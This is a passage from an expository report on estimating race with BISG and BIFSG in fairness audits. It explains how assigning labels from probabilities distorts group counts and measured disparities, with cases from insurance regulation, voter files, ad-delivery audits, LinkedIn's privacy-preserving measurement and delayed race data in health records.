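The paper's 73.9% "accuracy" for Black voters is the share of Black labels that are correct (280,480 out of 379,681). The share of Black voters who are labelled Black is 65% (280,480 out of 433,825). For White voters the second share is the higher one, with 86% of White labels correct and 91% of White voters labelled White. An auditor needs both figures, as the mortgage example showed.

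A more important limitation is that the premiums assume everyone has the same car, credit and driving record, so race can affect them only through ZIP code, age and sex. The $2.655 gap is therefore a real difference in quotes for a standard driver, but it may be far from the difference in what Black and White drivers pay. The data also contain no insurance claims, so they cannot show whether the gap reflects risk, which was the main question in the earlier audits.

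The design probably exaggerates the effect of location too. A premium that varied with each person's driving record would be less closely tied to the ZIP code that BIFSG uses. The errors might then enlarge the gap less, and mixing might have the larger effect. In an audit of life insurance approvals, for example, either effect could be larger.

Auditing this dataset doesn't require guessing each person's race, because everyone of the same age group and sex in a ZIP code has the same premium. An auditor who knew the racial composition of each combination of ZIP code, age group and sex could use proportional weighting and recover the $2.655 exactly. Xin and colleagues tested only the highest-probability rule, so their results are evidence against that rule but not against every use of BIFSG.

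### Colorado's unfinished testing rule

A Colorado law prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly by race and other characteristics, including through external data and algorithms (Colorado General Assembly, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data*, 2021). External data includes credit scores, purchasing habits and home ownership. The law left the details to the state's insurance regulator.

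In September 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance released *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, which proposed testing rules for life insurers only. It would require insurers to estimate each applicant's race with BIFSG, using four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and White. They would then run two regressions, one on whether they approved the application and one on the premium. Both would include estimated race and could control for policy type, the amount insured, age, gender and tobacco use.

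Further tests would follow if a group's approval rate differed from that of White applicants by at least 5 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. For premiums, they would follow if the difference was statistically significant and the group's rate was at least 5% above the average for all policies.

Label errors could put an insurer on the wrong side of these thresholds in either direction. Suppose the true gap in approval rates is 6 points. If mixing shrank it as much as it did for Black voters in North Carolina, the insurer would find a gap of 3.9 points and stop. If the true gap were 4 points and errors linked to location enlarged it by 29%, the insurer would find 5.2 points and have to continue.

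The draft specifies BIFSG, which produces probabilities, but calls for separate dummy variables for Hispanic, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander in the regression. Dummy variables normally take the value 0 or 1, and the draft has no rule for converting the probabilities. An insurer could use the highest-probability rule or a threshold rule, or argue for entering the probabilities directly. The draft also does not specify the size of the geographic area or how to handle names missing from the tables. Two insurers with identical customers could therefore follow the draft and get different results.

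In the follow-up test, the insurer would run its model with and without estimated race and compare the coefficient of each external variable. The draft would deem a variable, such as credit score, unfairly discriminatory if its coefficient changed at all, even though coefficients nearly always change a little when an analyst adds a related variable. Estimated race also contains information about the applicant's address, so a coefficient could change because of local conditions unrelated to race.

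Insurers objected to the rigid method, and in June 2024 their trade association, the American Council of Life Insurers, proposed an alternative that would allow BISG, BIFSG or another approved method and give more choice of controls. Xin and colleagues report that the alternative would also adjust for the output of the insurer's own model. This would narrow the test considerably, because if a model gave Black applicants worse scores and the insurer followed the scores exactly, the adjusted regression would find no disparity. The same question of what to control for arose with predicted claims in Britain, and here it matters more than the choice between BISG and BIFSG.

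The Colorado Division of Insurance has since extended its general rules to car insurers, but has not specified how they should test their data. *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), in force since 15 October 2025, requires car and health insurers that use external data to have policies and controls to find out whether it may lead to racial discrimination. They must document any quantitative tests that the Division requires and, from 2026, report on their compliance every July. For car insurers, external data includes location and data from devices that monitor driving.

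Colorado does not yet require car insurers to run quantitative tests for racial discrimination. In *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), the law firm Debevoise noted that the 2023 draft testing rules had not been updated, and argued that BIFSG would introduce a significant error rate. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the regulator reissued a bulletin on 10 June 2026 confirming that insurers may leave the description of quantitative testing out of their annual reports until it adopts testing rules. Car insurers in Colorado must have a system for managing the risk of racial discrimination, but no rule specifies how they should infer race or what size of gap they should act on.

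### New York's broader guidance

New York's approach is looser. Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024) reports that the state's financial regulator issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on 11 July 2024. The letter sets out what the regulator expects of insurers that use external data or AI in underwriting and pricing. Xin and colleagues still cited the letter as part of the regulatory framework in March 2026.

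Insurers should check whether external data correlate with membership of a protected class in a way that may lead to unlawful discrimination. They may use the data they have or infer the class with "accepted statistical methodologies", which seems to permit BISG and BIFSG without requiring either. If they find a correlation, they must consider whether a legitimate business necessity requires the data, according to Alston & Bird (2024). The regulator also encourages insurers to check whether their decisions and prices disproportionately affect protected groups, but it does not expect them to collect race data to do so.

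This leaves nearly every choice of scheme to the insurer. It may use labels or probabilities, and there is no numerical threshold for when a gap is too large. It could even calculate the correlation across ZIP codes instead of customers. Correlations across areas can be far stronger than those across individuals, as Robinson's literacy figures showed. The same credit score might therefore look like a close proxy for race in one insurer's assessment and a weak one in another's.

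## Voter files and online advertising

Most US states, including California, do not ask for race when people register to vote, according to *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026). Florida, North Carolina and a few others do, and they publish the answers with voters' names and addresses, so researchers can check estimates of race against voters' own answers, as several of the studies above did. For other states, campaigns and researchers often buy national voter files in which a data company has estimated race where it is missing.

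*Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2025) examines a file from one such company, TargetSmart. The file gives each voter a probability for each of five groups and a single label, which is nearly always the group with the highest probability. In North Carolina, it labeled 28.2% fewer voters as Black than had reported being Black, a shortfall of more than 400,000 people. Part of the shortfall came from inaccurate probabilities, and the rest came from turning probabilities into labels, which can cause an undercount even when every probability is correct.

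### How correct probabilities give wrong counts

Suppose 100 voters share a surname and a neighbourhood, and each has a 40% probability of being Black and a 60% probability of being White. The highest-probability rule labels all 100 White. The auditor can expect 60 of these labels to be correct, more than any other rule would give, but none of the about 40 Black voters is labelled Black.

The errors all go in the same direction, so they do not cancel out. Members of a small group are especially likely to be assigned to another group, since there are few names and places for which the small group is the most likely one.

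We can compare the rules by adding another 100 voters who each have a 10% probability of being Black. The 200 voters then include about 50 Black people.

| Rule | Black labels, 40% voters | Black labels, 10% voters | Expected correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-probability rule | 0 | 0 | 150 of 200 |
| Threshold rule, 80% cut-off | nobody labelled | 0 | 90 of 100 |
| Random draw | about 40 | about 10 | 134 of 200 |
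| Matching the overall total | 50 | 0 | 140 of 200 |
| Matching the total in each set | 40 | 10 | 134 of 200 |

A *random draw* picks each voter's label with chances equal to that voter's probabilities. The group totals are about right, but many individual labels are wrong. A voter with a 40% probability of being Black is correctly labeled as Black or not Black only 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²).

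Dong and colleagues instead choose all the labels together. Their *matching* method adds up the probabilities, which gives 50 Black voters here, and then assigns 50 Black labels where doing so reduces accuracy least. Changing a label from White to Black loses an average of 0.2 correct labels for a voter with a 40% probability of being Black and 0.8 for a voter with a 10% probability, so all 50 labels go to voters with a 40% probability.

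This gets the total number of Black voters right but puts them in the wrong places. If the two sets of voters lived in different counties, one county would appear to be 50% Black instead of 40%, and the other would appear to have no Black voters. An auditor can instead match the total in each county, but in this example that is no more accurate than a lottery, because the voters within each county are indistinguishable.

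Better predictions reduce the problem, but only a model that is always certain and always right is sure to give correct counts. Dong and colleagues assume *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that 40% of the people with a 40% probability of being Black are in fact Black. They prove that the highest-probability rule then cannot overstate any group's share by more than the model's average error, which is the average probability that the model gives to wrong answers. For the voters with a 40% probability of being Black and a 60% probability of being White, that error is 0.48, and the rule overstates the White share by 0.40.

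### The undercount in a national voter file

The TargetSmart file covers 261.5 million voters. Dong and colleagues checked it against 6.4 million North Carolina voters who had reported belonging to one of the five groups. They applied the highest-probability rule to the 3% of records the company had left unlabeled. The table splits the errors for three groups into two parts, each as a percentage of the group's self-reported number.

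| Group | Error from the probabilities | Further error from labelling | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −16% | −12% | −28% |
| Asian | +11% | −31% | −20% |
| Native American | +64% | −97% | −33% |

The labels lower the Black share of these voters from 22.7% to about 16%. They also undercount Hispanic voters by 15% and overcount White voters by 10%. Adding up the probabilities greatly overcounts Native American voters, but the labels undercount them by a third. This happens because the model gives many voters a small probability of being Native American but rarely makes that the most likely group.

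In most other states nobody knows the true figures, so the team compared counts based on the company's labels with the sums of the company's probabilities. The label counts showed fewer voters of colour in every state except Hawaii and New Mexico. The undercount tended to be larger where the White majority was larger.

Labels assigned under the highest-probability and threshold rules also make mostly White counties in North Carolina look even Whiter than they are. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that BISG mislabels Black and Hispanic voters as White more often in neighbourhoods with higher incomes and more education. Black residents of mostly White areas, who may face the most discrimination, are therefore the most likely to be missing from the Black group.

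The next table shows how each rule performed in North Carolina. The mismatch is the difference between a group's labelled and self-reported shares, summed over the five groups.

| Rule | Correct labels | Mismatch (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule, 80% cut-off | 92.8% of those labelled | 35.2 |
| Highest-probability rule | 84.4% | 15.0 |
| Balanced optimisation | 84.6% | 7.9 |
| Matching the state total | 84.1% | 7.4 |
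| Matching each county's total | 83.4% | 7.4 |
| Random draw | 77.6% | 7.4 |

The threshold rule looks accurate only because it drops 32% of the voters. It labels just 63% of all voters correctly, and it has by far the largest mismatch.

The balanced optimisation is a compromise between accuracy and correct totals. It chooses the labels that maximise

γ × (average probability of the chosen labels) − (1 − γ) × (mismatch with the target shares)

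where γ lies between 0 and 1 and the target shares come from summing the model's own probabilities. A γ of 1 gives the highest-probability rule, and as γ approaches 0 the result approaches matching. The table uses 0.9.

Matching the state total reduced accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, far less than in the invented example. Real voter files probably contain many people for whom two groups are almost equally likely, and changing their labels has little effect on accuracy. The company's probabilities were also too low for Black voters, so some of the changes corrected mistakes. This may be why the balanced version was slightly more accurate than the highest-probability rule.

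Solving the problem for millions of voters at once takes a lot of computing. Dong and colleagues therefore solved it for about 10,000 voters and trained a simple model to reproduce the resulting labels. The model matched about 99% of them.

A mismatch of 7.4 points remains because no labelling method can correct errors in the probabilities. Matching can even do worse than the highest-probability rule. When the team repeated the analysis with public data and models from Greengard and Gelman, two of the models gave White voters probabilities that were much too low. Matching preserved that error, while the highest-probability rule happened to offset it because it favours White labels.

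### Correct counts and correct gaps

Labels with the right totals can still give the wrong disparity. Among the 100 voters with a 40% probability of being Black, the choice of which 40 to label Black is arbitrary, so those labeled Black will have about the same turnout as those labeled White, however large the real gap. If the labels are drawn at random, the estimated averages for a large population are about the same as under proportional weighting, with some added noise. Matched labels are useful for counting voters or deciding whom to contact, but for measuring a gap they are no better than the original probabilities.

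*ℓBISG* proves that, even with perfect probabilities, the highest-probability rule shrinks the gap within each place towards zero by the factor p − q from the insurance example. The proof assumes that there are two groups and that surnames are unrelated to the outcome once race and place are known. If the assumption about surnames fails, or if an auditor pools different places, labels can exaggerate the gap, as they did with mortgages.

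Dong and colleagues recommend using the probabilities directly whenever the task allows it. In their analysis of turnout by race and income, doing so reproduced the results from self-reported race, while labels gave biased estimates. But for party registration in the same state, proportional weighting found less than a third of the true Black–White gap. Black and White voters with the same name and address probably differ much more in party than in turnout.

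### Better probabilities

A census count of zero can produce bad probabilities. For each group, BISG multiplies the probability based on surname by the share of that group that lives in a place. If the census recorded no Black residents on a block, a Black family that lives there gets a 0% probability of being Black, whatever its surname. The family may have moved in after the census, or the census may have missed it.

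In 2022 Kosuke Imai, Santiago Olivella and Evan Rosenman proposed a correction that treats census counts as uncertain measurements of the true population. An invented block shows why this matters. The census recorded 100 White residents and no Black ones, and 90% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 10% White. Assume that the country has 200 million White and 40 million Black residents. Ordinary BISG gives a resident with this surname a 0% probability of being Black. If the block really has one Black resident, the products become

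Black: 0.9 × 1 ÷ 40,000,000 = 0.0000000225
White: 0.1 × 100 ÷ 200,000,000 = 0.00000005

and the probability rises to 31%. (The actual method estimates the uncertainty with a statistical model instead of simply adding a person.) Proportional weighting now counts 0.31 of this resident towards the Black average. The highest-probability rule still labels the resident White, so it discards the whole improvement.

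Imai and his co-authors also added names from the voter files of Southern states, because the census surname table is incomplete. The table omits surnames with fewer than 100 holders, which excludes many minority surnames, as Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues point out. About 10% of people have a surname missing from the table, according to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026). BISG normally treats such a surname as if its holders had the same racial make-up as the whole country. The paper's method instead predicts the surname's racial make-up from listed surnames that resemble it.

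Greengard and Gelman's raking method addresses the false assumption that surnames and places are independent within each racial group. It adjusts the BISG estimates for all voters in a state until they match both the number of voters in each racial group, from a Census Bureau survey, and the number of voters with each surname in each county, from the voter list.

Suppose the BISG estimates add up to 900,000 Hispanic voters but the survey indicates 1 million. Raking multiplies every Hispanic estimate by 1.11. If BISG counted ten voters with the same surname and county as 5 Hispanic and 5 White, their estimates now add up to 10.56. The next step scales them back to ten, which leaves 5.26 Hispanic and 4.74 White. The state total then no longer matches the survey, so the procedure repeats both steps until the figures settle.

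In North Carolina, raking cut the average error in group sizes from 7% to 3% in 2020, an improvement similar to Florida's. Raking requires reliable racial totals for the population under study, which exist for a state's voters but usually not for a lender's applicants or a website's users.

Assigning each voter a single label can also undo this kind of progress. One of the models in Greengard and Gelman's data gives roughly correct totals for Black and White voters, but Dong and colleagues found that labeling each voter with the model's most probable race still undercounted Black voters. *ℓBISG* reports that in Florida, labels from ordinary BISG overstated the White share of voters by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Summing the same probabilities understated the White share by only 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

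Some errors remain after all of these corrections. If an Asian woman marries a White man and takes his surname, her new name suggests the wrong group. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) finds that such surnames bias even weighted estimates of turnout and party support for Asian and Hispanic women. The bias is largest in states where the group is small. Across the study's six states, predictions based only on census data about interracial marriage had a correlation with the actual bias of 0.83 for the Democratic share and 0.72 for turnout. An auditor could therefore at least anticipate the bias in states without self-reported race.

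### Auditing who sees an advertisement

A company that advertises on a social network chooses a target audience, and the platform's algorithm decides who in that audience sees the ad. Outside auditors want to know whether the algorithm shows job or housing ads less often to Black users. A low Black share among the viewers of one ad is not enough evidence, because Black users may have been online less that day or other advertisers may have outbid the auditor for them.

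In 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues addressed this with *paired ads*. The auditor runs two ads at the same time for the same audience, such as an ad for a job that mostly White people hold and a neutral ad. Anything that affects both ads equally drops out of the comparison, so the auditor can attribute a difference in the viewers' racial make-up to the algorithm. Their findings prompted a Justice Department lawsuit against Meta, which agreed in 2022 to build a system to reduce such differences.

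These auditors took race from voter files, which limits them to a handful of states. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) studies what happens when auditors use BISG instead. Auditors cannot use proportional weighting here because they must choose whom to put in the Black and White halves of the audience, and because the platform reports only totals, so they never learn which individuals saw an ad. Imana and colleagues therefore used a threshold rule.

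The rule was tested with a 50% cut-off on 100,000 North Carolina voters. Of the people it labelled Black, 47% were White and 3% belonged to other groups. Of the people it labelled White, 14% were Black.

An example with these error rates shows the consequences. The auditor selects 15,000 people for each half of the audience, and the neutral ad reaches 6.5% of everyone. The algorithm shows the job ad to Black users 10% less often than that and to all others 10% more often. The auditor calls the skew significant if the test statistic exceeds 1.64. (The calculation follows the paper's model, but the paper does not include this example.)

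| | Correct labels | BISG labels | BISG labels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black share of viewers, neutral ad | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.1% |
| Black share of viewers, job ad | 45.0% | 48.3% | 28.8% |
| Skew (points) | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Test statistic | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

With BISG labels, the auditor finds only a third of the skew and concludes that it could be due to chance. Half of the people in the audience labeled Black are not Black, and the algorithm shows them the job ad more often, which offsets the Black users who do not see it. Some people in the audience labeled White are Black, which lowers the number of people in that audience who see the ad. Both errors shrink the measured difference between the two audiences.

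Imana and colleagues simulated audits with different amounts of skew. With an audience of 10,000, the auditor missed skews that reduced the Black share of viewers from 50% to between about 37% and 46%, although correct labels would have revealed them. Larger audiences narrowed this range.

### Correcting for the wrong labels

The auditor can estimate the true skew from the platform's totals if the error rates are known. In the example, 976 people labelled Black and 1,044 people labelled White see the job ad. Let R be the normal delivery rate, S the factor by which the algorithm changes it for Black users, and 2 − S the factor for everyone else. Then

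976 = 15,000 × R × [0.497 S + 0.503 (2 − S)]
1,044 = 15,000 × R × [0.144 S + 0.856 (2 − S)]

The solution is R = 6.5% and S = 0.9, the values used to construct the example. The auditor uses them to work out how many viewers with each label were really Black or White, and repeats the significance test with the corrected counts. In the simulations, this revealed the skews that the uncorrected test had missed.

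The correction gives a better estimate of the size of the skew, but its significance test understates the uncertainty. Even when the algorithm has no skew, chance produces small differences between the ads. With these error rates, the correction enlarges those differences about 2.5 times, but the test still uses roughly the ordinary margin of error. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that the corrected test would report skew in about a fifth to a quarter of audits where there was none, instead of the intended 5%. The simulations could not detect this because they modelled only the expected errors. Imana and colleagues list the missing variation as future work.

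The uncorrected test does not have this problem. Imana and colleagues prove that, under their model, wrong labels do not create skew where none exists. An auditor could therefore use the uncorrected test to detect skew and the correction to estimate its size. The auditor in the example would need about eight times as many people to make the uncorrected test as sensitive as a test with correct labels.

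More accurate labels would be cheaper. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 70% reduced the White share of the people labelled Black from 47% to 38%. For this task a high cut-off makes more sense than the matching method of Dong and colleagues, which gives some people a label that is probably wrong to get the totals right. But the audience then consists of people with distinctive names or from segregated neighbourhoods, whom the algorithm may treat differently from other members of their groups.

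The study's error rates are surprisingly high. If the probabilities were calibrated, more than half of the people above a 50% cut-off would be Black, but slightly fewer than half were. In the tax study, which used the same cut-off and a method that also used first names, about a third of the Black labels in North Carolina were wrong. Auditors with better probabilities would see less dilution.

The result also depends on the assumption that the algorithm responds to people's true race. If it responds to their neighbourhood instead, the labels would hide less of the skew and could exaggerate it, as they did with car insurance quotes. Imana and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that Meta's algorithm uses detailed data on users' behaviour, which may reflect race better than BISG does, but behaviour also reflects neighbourhood.

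Meta's system measures skew with BISG and a 50% cut-off. Imana and colleagues could not tell from the system's published description whether it allows for labelling errors. If it does not, Meta may underestimate the skew it agreed to reduce.

### LinkedIn's estimates from its own records

A platform that audits itself can link each user's estimated race to what its algorithm did for that user, so it does not need labels. LinkedIn's system uses proportional weighting and combines BISG probabilities for most US members with the survey answers of the 6% who reported their race.

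Two teams within the company share the work. The product team encrypts the outcomes it holds, such as whether a classifier raised a false alarm about a member. The encryption allows the testing team, which has the race probabilities, to multiply each outcome by a probability and add up the results without seeing any outcome. The product team then decrypts only the group totals. Proportional weighting suits this arrangement because it needs little more than multiplication and addition.

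Encryption does not stop somebody from running many slightly different tests and working out a member's survey answer from the changes in the totals. Badrinarayanan and colleagues therefore alter the data in two ways before a test:

- They replace 5.26% of the survey answers with a random other group, so nobody can be sure that a particular answer is real.
- They reduce any probability above 82.5% to below that level and distribute the difference among the other five groups. Survey answers, which start at 100%, then look like BISG estimates.

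These changes matter little for large groups but a great deal for small ones. Suppose 10,000 members answered the survey, of whom 7,000 are White and 50 are American Indian or Alaska Native. The random replacement leaves 47 of the 50 in their group and moves about 105 other people into it. The reduction from 100% to 82.5% then gives every other respondent a small weight in the group as well, about 3.5% each if the difference is spread evenly. The table shows how much of each group's total weight comes from its real members. (The paper does not report these figures.)

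| | White (7,000 people) | American Indian or Alaska Native (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After random replacement | 99.5% | 31% |
| After both changes | 98% | 8% |

If a classifier had a false alarm rate of 10% for the 50 Native respondents and 5% for everyone else, these records would show a rate of about 5.4% for the group. An auditor would probably miss that the classifier raises false alarms about Native people twice as often as about everyone else. The survey covers only a small part of the membership, but its answers are the most reliable information LinkedIn has about small groups, and BISG is a poor substitute.

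LinkedIn could correct much of the distortion on average, because it knows the probability of each replacement. It can expect about 105 of the 152 people recorded as Native after the first change to be there by chance. It could subtract those 105 from the count and correct the group's average similarly, although random error would remain large. Badrinarayanan and colleagues left this correction for future work.

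Their published examples cover only White and Black members. They estimated that 23.3% of White members and 21.9% of Black members hold senior roles. In a separate LinkedIn analysis based on the survey alone, the figures were 34.6% and 33.4%. The gap between White and Black members is similar in both, but the much higher percentages in the survey suggest that senior people were more likely to answer it, though the samples also differ in other ways.

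*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system was in regular use by June 2026. LinkedIn had extended the encrypted calculations to more complicated measures, such as those that need division or a significance test, and had used them on two of its ranking systems. The system still replaces some survey answers at random and caps high probabilities, so there is reason for caution about its results for small groups.

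For *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues collected the search results that recruiters would see for a wide range of occupations and inferred the candidates' race and gender. Outsiders can check a company's claims this way, but they lack the company's survey answers to test their inferred labels against.

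## Health records with missing or late race data

Medical records usually have a field for race, but staff often leave it empty or fill it in months later. The simplest response is to calculate disparities from the complete records and ignore the rest, which statisticians call *complete-case analysis*. This is also an assignment scheme, because it counts patients with a recorded race towards their own group and everyone else towards none, much as the threshold rule drops people whose race is uncertain.

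### When leaving records out is harmless

Suppose that race is missing for a share m of a group's patients. Then, for that group,

complete-case average − true average = m × (average with race recorded − average with race missing)

The error is zero if, within each group, patients with and without a recorded race have the same average outcome, even if race is missing more often in one group than in another. The gap between two groups can also be right when both averages are wrong by the same amount.

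In the next table, the diabetes rate among patients with a recorded race is always 12% in group A and 8% in group B, so complete-case analysis always gives a gap of 4 points. (The figures are invented.)

| Race missing in A | Race missing in B | Extra diabetes among patients with missing race | True rate, A | True rate, B | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | none | 12% | 8% | 4 points |
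| 40% | 40% | 5 points | 14% | 10% | 4 points |
| 40% | 10% | 5 points | 14% | 8.5% | 5.5 points |

Only the last row has a biased gap. An auditor who has nothing but the complete records cannot tell which row applies.

An auditor calculates a group's infection rate by dividing its cases by its census population. Cases with no recorded race are left out of the case count, but those patients are still counted in the population, so the rates come out too low. If 40% of cases in each of two groups lack race, true rates of 30 and 20 per 1,000 residents become 18 and 12. The ratio is still 1.5, but the difference falls from 10 to 6 per 1,000.

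### Race that arrives late

Some missing race data are recorded later, so researchers can see what an earlier audit would have got wrong. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) tests complete-case analysis this way on the American Family Cohort, which holds records from more than 1,000 primary care practices across all 50 US states. Every change to a record has a date, so the researchers could reconstruct what an auditor would have seen at any point.

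In a study of 5.3 million adults whose race was on record by early 2024, the race data arrived after the first date on which it could have been available for 73% of them, and at least 60 days late for more than half. The dates show when information reached the database, so a practice may have known a patient's race all along. The delays matter most to outside auditors who depend on the pooled records.

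Patients with late race data differed from the others:

| | Race on time | Race late |
|---|---|---|
| White | 77.5% | 81.2% |
| Hispanic | 13.5% | 10.0% |
| Average visits per year | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Hypertension diagnosis | 20.2% | 26.9% |
| Electrocardiogram | 18.6% | 29.8% |

People who see their doctor more often have their race recorded later, which seems odd. Part of the reason may be that the study left out about 900,000 patients who never had a usable race record. A patient whose race is missing at first has more chances to supply it by coming back often, and frequent visitors tend to be less healthy. Those who came only once or twice may never have supplied it, in which case they are not in the table.

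Delays also varied with the software a practice used. Reluctance to answer did not seem to play a large role, since White patients were only slightly over- or under-represented among those whose entry changed from "declined" or "unknown" to a known race.

To measure how late race data affects disparities, Gosciak and colleagues held the health outcomes of about 1.8 million patients fixed as of the first quarter of 2018. Race was recorded for 59% of these patients immediately after the quarter ended and for nearly all of them three years later. Because the outcomes were fixed, any change in a group's figures over that time must come from the race data.

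The next table shows by how many percentage points the early national figures were too low for three of the six outcomes. HbA1c is a blood test for diabetes. The last column gives the average absolute error in the gaps between pairs of groups.

| Outcome | American Indian or Alaska Native | Asian or Pacific Islander | Black | Hispanic | White | Average error in gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
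| Hypertension diagnosis | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Electrocardiogram | 1.1 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| HbA1c test | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 1.3 |

For HbA1c tests, the early figures were about a third below the true rate for Black and Hispanic patients. But they were too low by similar amounts for most groups, so the gaps between groups were much more accurate than the rates. The gaps were less accurate for electrocardiograms. The early data understated the rate for White patients by nearly 5 points and the rate for American Indian and Alaska Native patients by only 1, which distorted the gap between them by almost 4 points. In 14% of the electrocardiogram comparisons, the early data showed the wrong group with the higher rate.

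Errors can be larger for individual states and practices than for national averages. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than 5 percentage points. Among individual practices, 13.4% of estimated rates were wrong by more than 10 points. Chance must explain some of this, because a practice may have only a few dozen patients from a group. If a practice has 20 Black patients but has recorded race for only 12 of them, three diabetes diagnoses among those 12 give a rate of 25%. Five more diagnoses among the other eight would raise the rate to 40%.

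Errors of this size could affect payments. Michigan's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance for people with low incomes, links some payments to reductions in disparities on five measures, including HbA1c testing. Gosciak and colleagues warn that providers might benefit from late race data, deliberately or not, if an early audit makes their results look better. The problem seems to have eased over time, since delays had only a small effect on a similar analysis for early 2019.

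### Better guesses without better gaps

An auditor who cannot wait three years could estimate race instead. Gosciak and colleagues tried BIFSG with proportional weighting. They measured BIFSG's accuracy for individuals with the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen member of a group a higher probability of belonging to that group than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing would score 50% and a perfect model 100%. BIFSG scored 93.6% for Hispanic patients but only 67.5% for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

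Compared with the early records, BIFSG reduced the average error in the groups' rates for all six outcomes. But it significantly reduced the error in the gaps between groups for only three: diabetes diagnoses, electrocardiograms and HbA1c tests.

These results are compatible because a gap depends on how the errors of two groups combine. The early records made nearly every group's rate too low, and similar errors cancel when the auditor subtracts one rate from another. BIFSG often made the rates for minority groups too high but never did so for White patients. An invented example shows what this can do:

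| | Black patients | White patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 30% | 22% | 8 points |
| Early records | 27% | 19% | 8 points |
| BIFSG | 31.5% | 21% | 10.5 points |

BIFSG at least halves the error for each group, yet only the early records give the correct gap.

A high AUROC does not rule this out, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks people. If the model halved everyone's estimated probability of being Black, its AUROC for identifying Black patients would stay the same. AUROC also doesn't measure health, so we can't use it to tell whether the patients whose race the model gets wrong are sicker than the rest.

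### COVID-19 cases without race

During the pandemic, health departments had to publish disparities long before their records were complete. *Missing Race and Ethnicity Data among COVID-19 Cases in Massachusetts* reports that 42% of US cases still had no race and ethnicity in March 2021. Officials and researchers dealt with the gaps in several ways, each of which amounts to a different scheme:

- They dropped whole areas. For a 2020 report on hotspots, *Disparities in Incidence of COVID-19 Among Underrepresented Racial/Ethnic Groups*, the analysts excluded 126 counties where more than half of the cases lacked race, then simulated different racial mixes for the missing cases elsewhere.
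- They filled in a default. *Alternative Methods for Grouping Race and Ethnicity to Monitor COVID-19 Outcomes* tests a rule that treats patients with missing ethnicity as non-Hispanic. A Hispanic patient whose record says only "White" then counts as a White case, which raises the White rate and leaves the Hispanic rate too low. About a third of records lacked ethnicity, and the paper cautions that the rule could shrink or enlarge disparities.
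- They imputed the missing values. Zhang, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Imputation of Missing Race and Ethnicity*, did this for national case data in which 35.8% of cases lacked race and 47.2% lacked ethnicity. Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with plausible values and combines the results.

*Estimating the Unknown* (2020) covers 19,637 cases from late February to mid-August 2020 in Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta. Of these, 36% had no recorded race or ethnicity. The researchers first used BISG to label every patient as Black, Hispanic, Asian, White or Other, then corrected the imputed values for their known errors.

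They then checked the labels against the patients whose race was on record. The labels were correct for 93% of patients labelled Black, 84% of those labelled Hispanic, 69% of those labelled Asian and 55% of those labelled White. BISG alone would therefore have counted far too many cases as White and too few as Black. One likely reason is that BISG estimates the race of residents in general, while the virus infected Black residents more often than White residents.

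In the last step, the team reassigned the patients with missing race according to these percentages and left recorded races unchanged. Of every 100 patients with missing race who had been labelled White, about 55 stayed White and the rest moved to the other groups in the proportions found in the check. The team repeated this 100,000 times with slightly different percentages to get a range of uncertainty.

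Compared with complete-case analysis, the difference in infection rates between Black and White residents grew 1.3-fold, and the difference between Hispanic and White residents grew 1.6-fold. (A revised version of the paper speaks of "notification rates", which is more accurate because many infections never reached the health department.)

Much of this growth comes from counting more cases. If race had been missing for 36% of cases in every group, restoring them would have multiplied every rate, and every difference between rates, by about 1.6. The Black–White difference grew by less because the restored cases were disproportionately White, so the estimated rate rose 1.7-fold for White residents and 1.5-fold for Black residents.

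The ratio between the Black and White rates therefore fell. If, for illustration, the complete-case rates were 20 per 1,000 for Black residents and 10 for White residents, the adjusted rates would be 30 and 17. The difference grows from 10 to 13, but the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.8. The study concludes that complete-case analysis may understate absolute disparities, which is correct for its data. But an auditor who reports ratios would find that complete-case analysis slightly overstated the disparity between Black and White residents.

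The correction also assumes that the labels are equally reliable for patients with and without a recorded race. If the patients with missing race were more often White, probably more than 55% of the White labels among them were right. The adjusted figures would still include too few White cases, and the true difference between Black and White residents would be smaller than the estimate.

Hospital figures from the same county show that complete-case analysis can fail badly when the outcome affects whether race is recorded. Nearly all hospitalised patients and everyone who died had a recorded race, so the incomplete records belonged mostly to people with milder illness. Among Black patients with a recorded race, 17% had been in hospital and 4.6% had died. The adjustment lowered these figures to 12% and 3.1%.

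### Assuming a level of error

The Fulton team could measure its errors because most patients had a recorded race. Auditors without recorded race data can ask how large the errors would have to be to change their conclusion. In *De-Biasing the Bias*, Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) developed this kind of *sensitivity analysis* for algorithms that support medical decisions.

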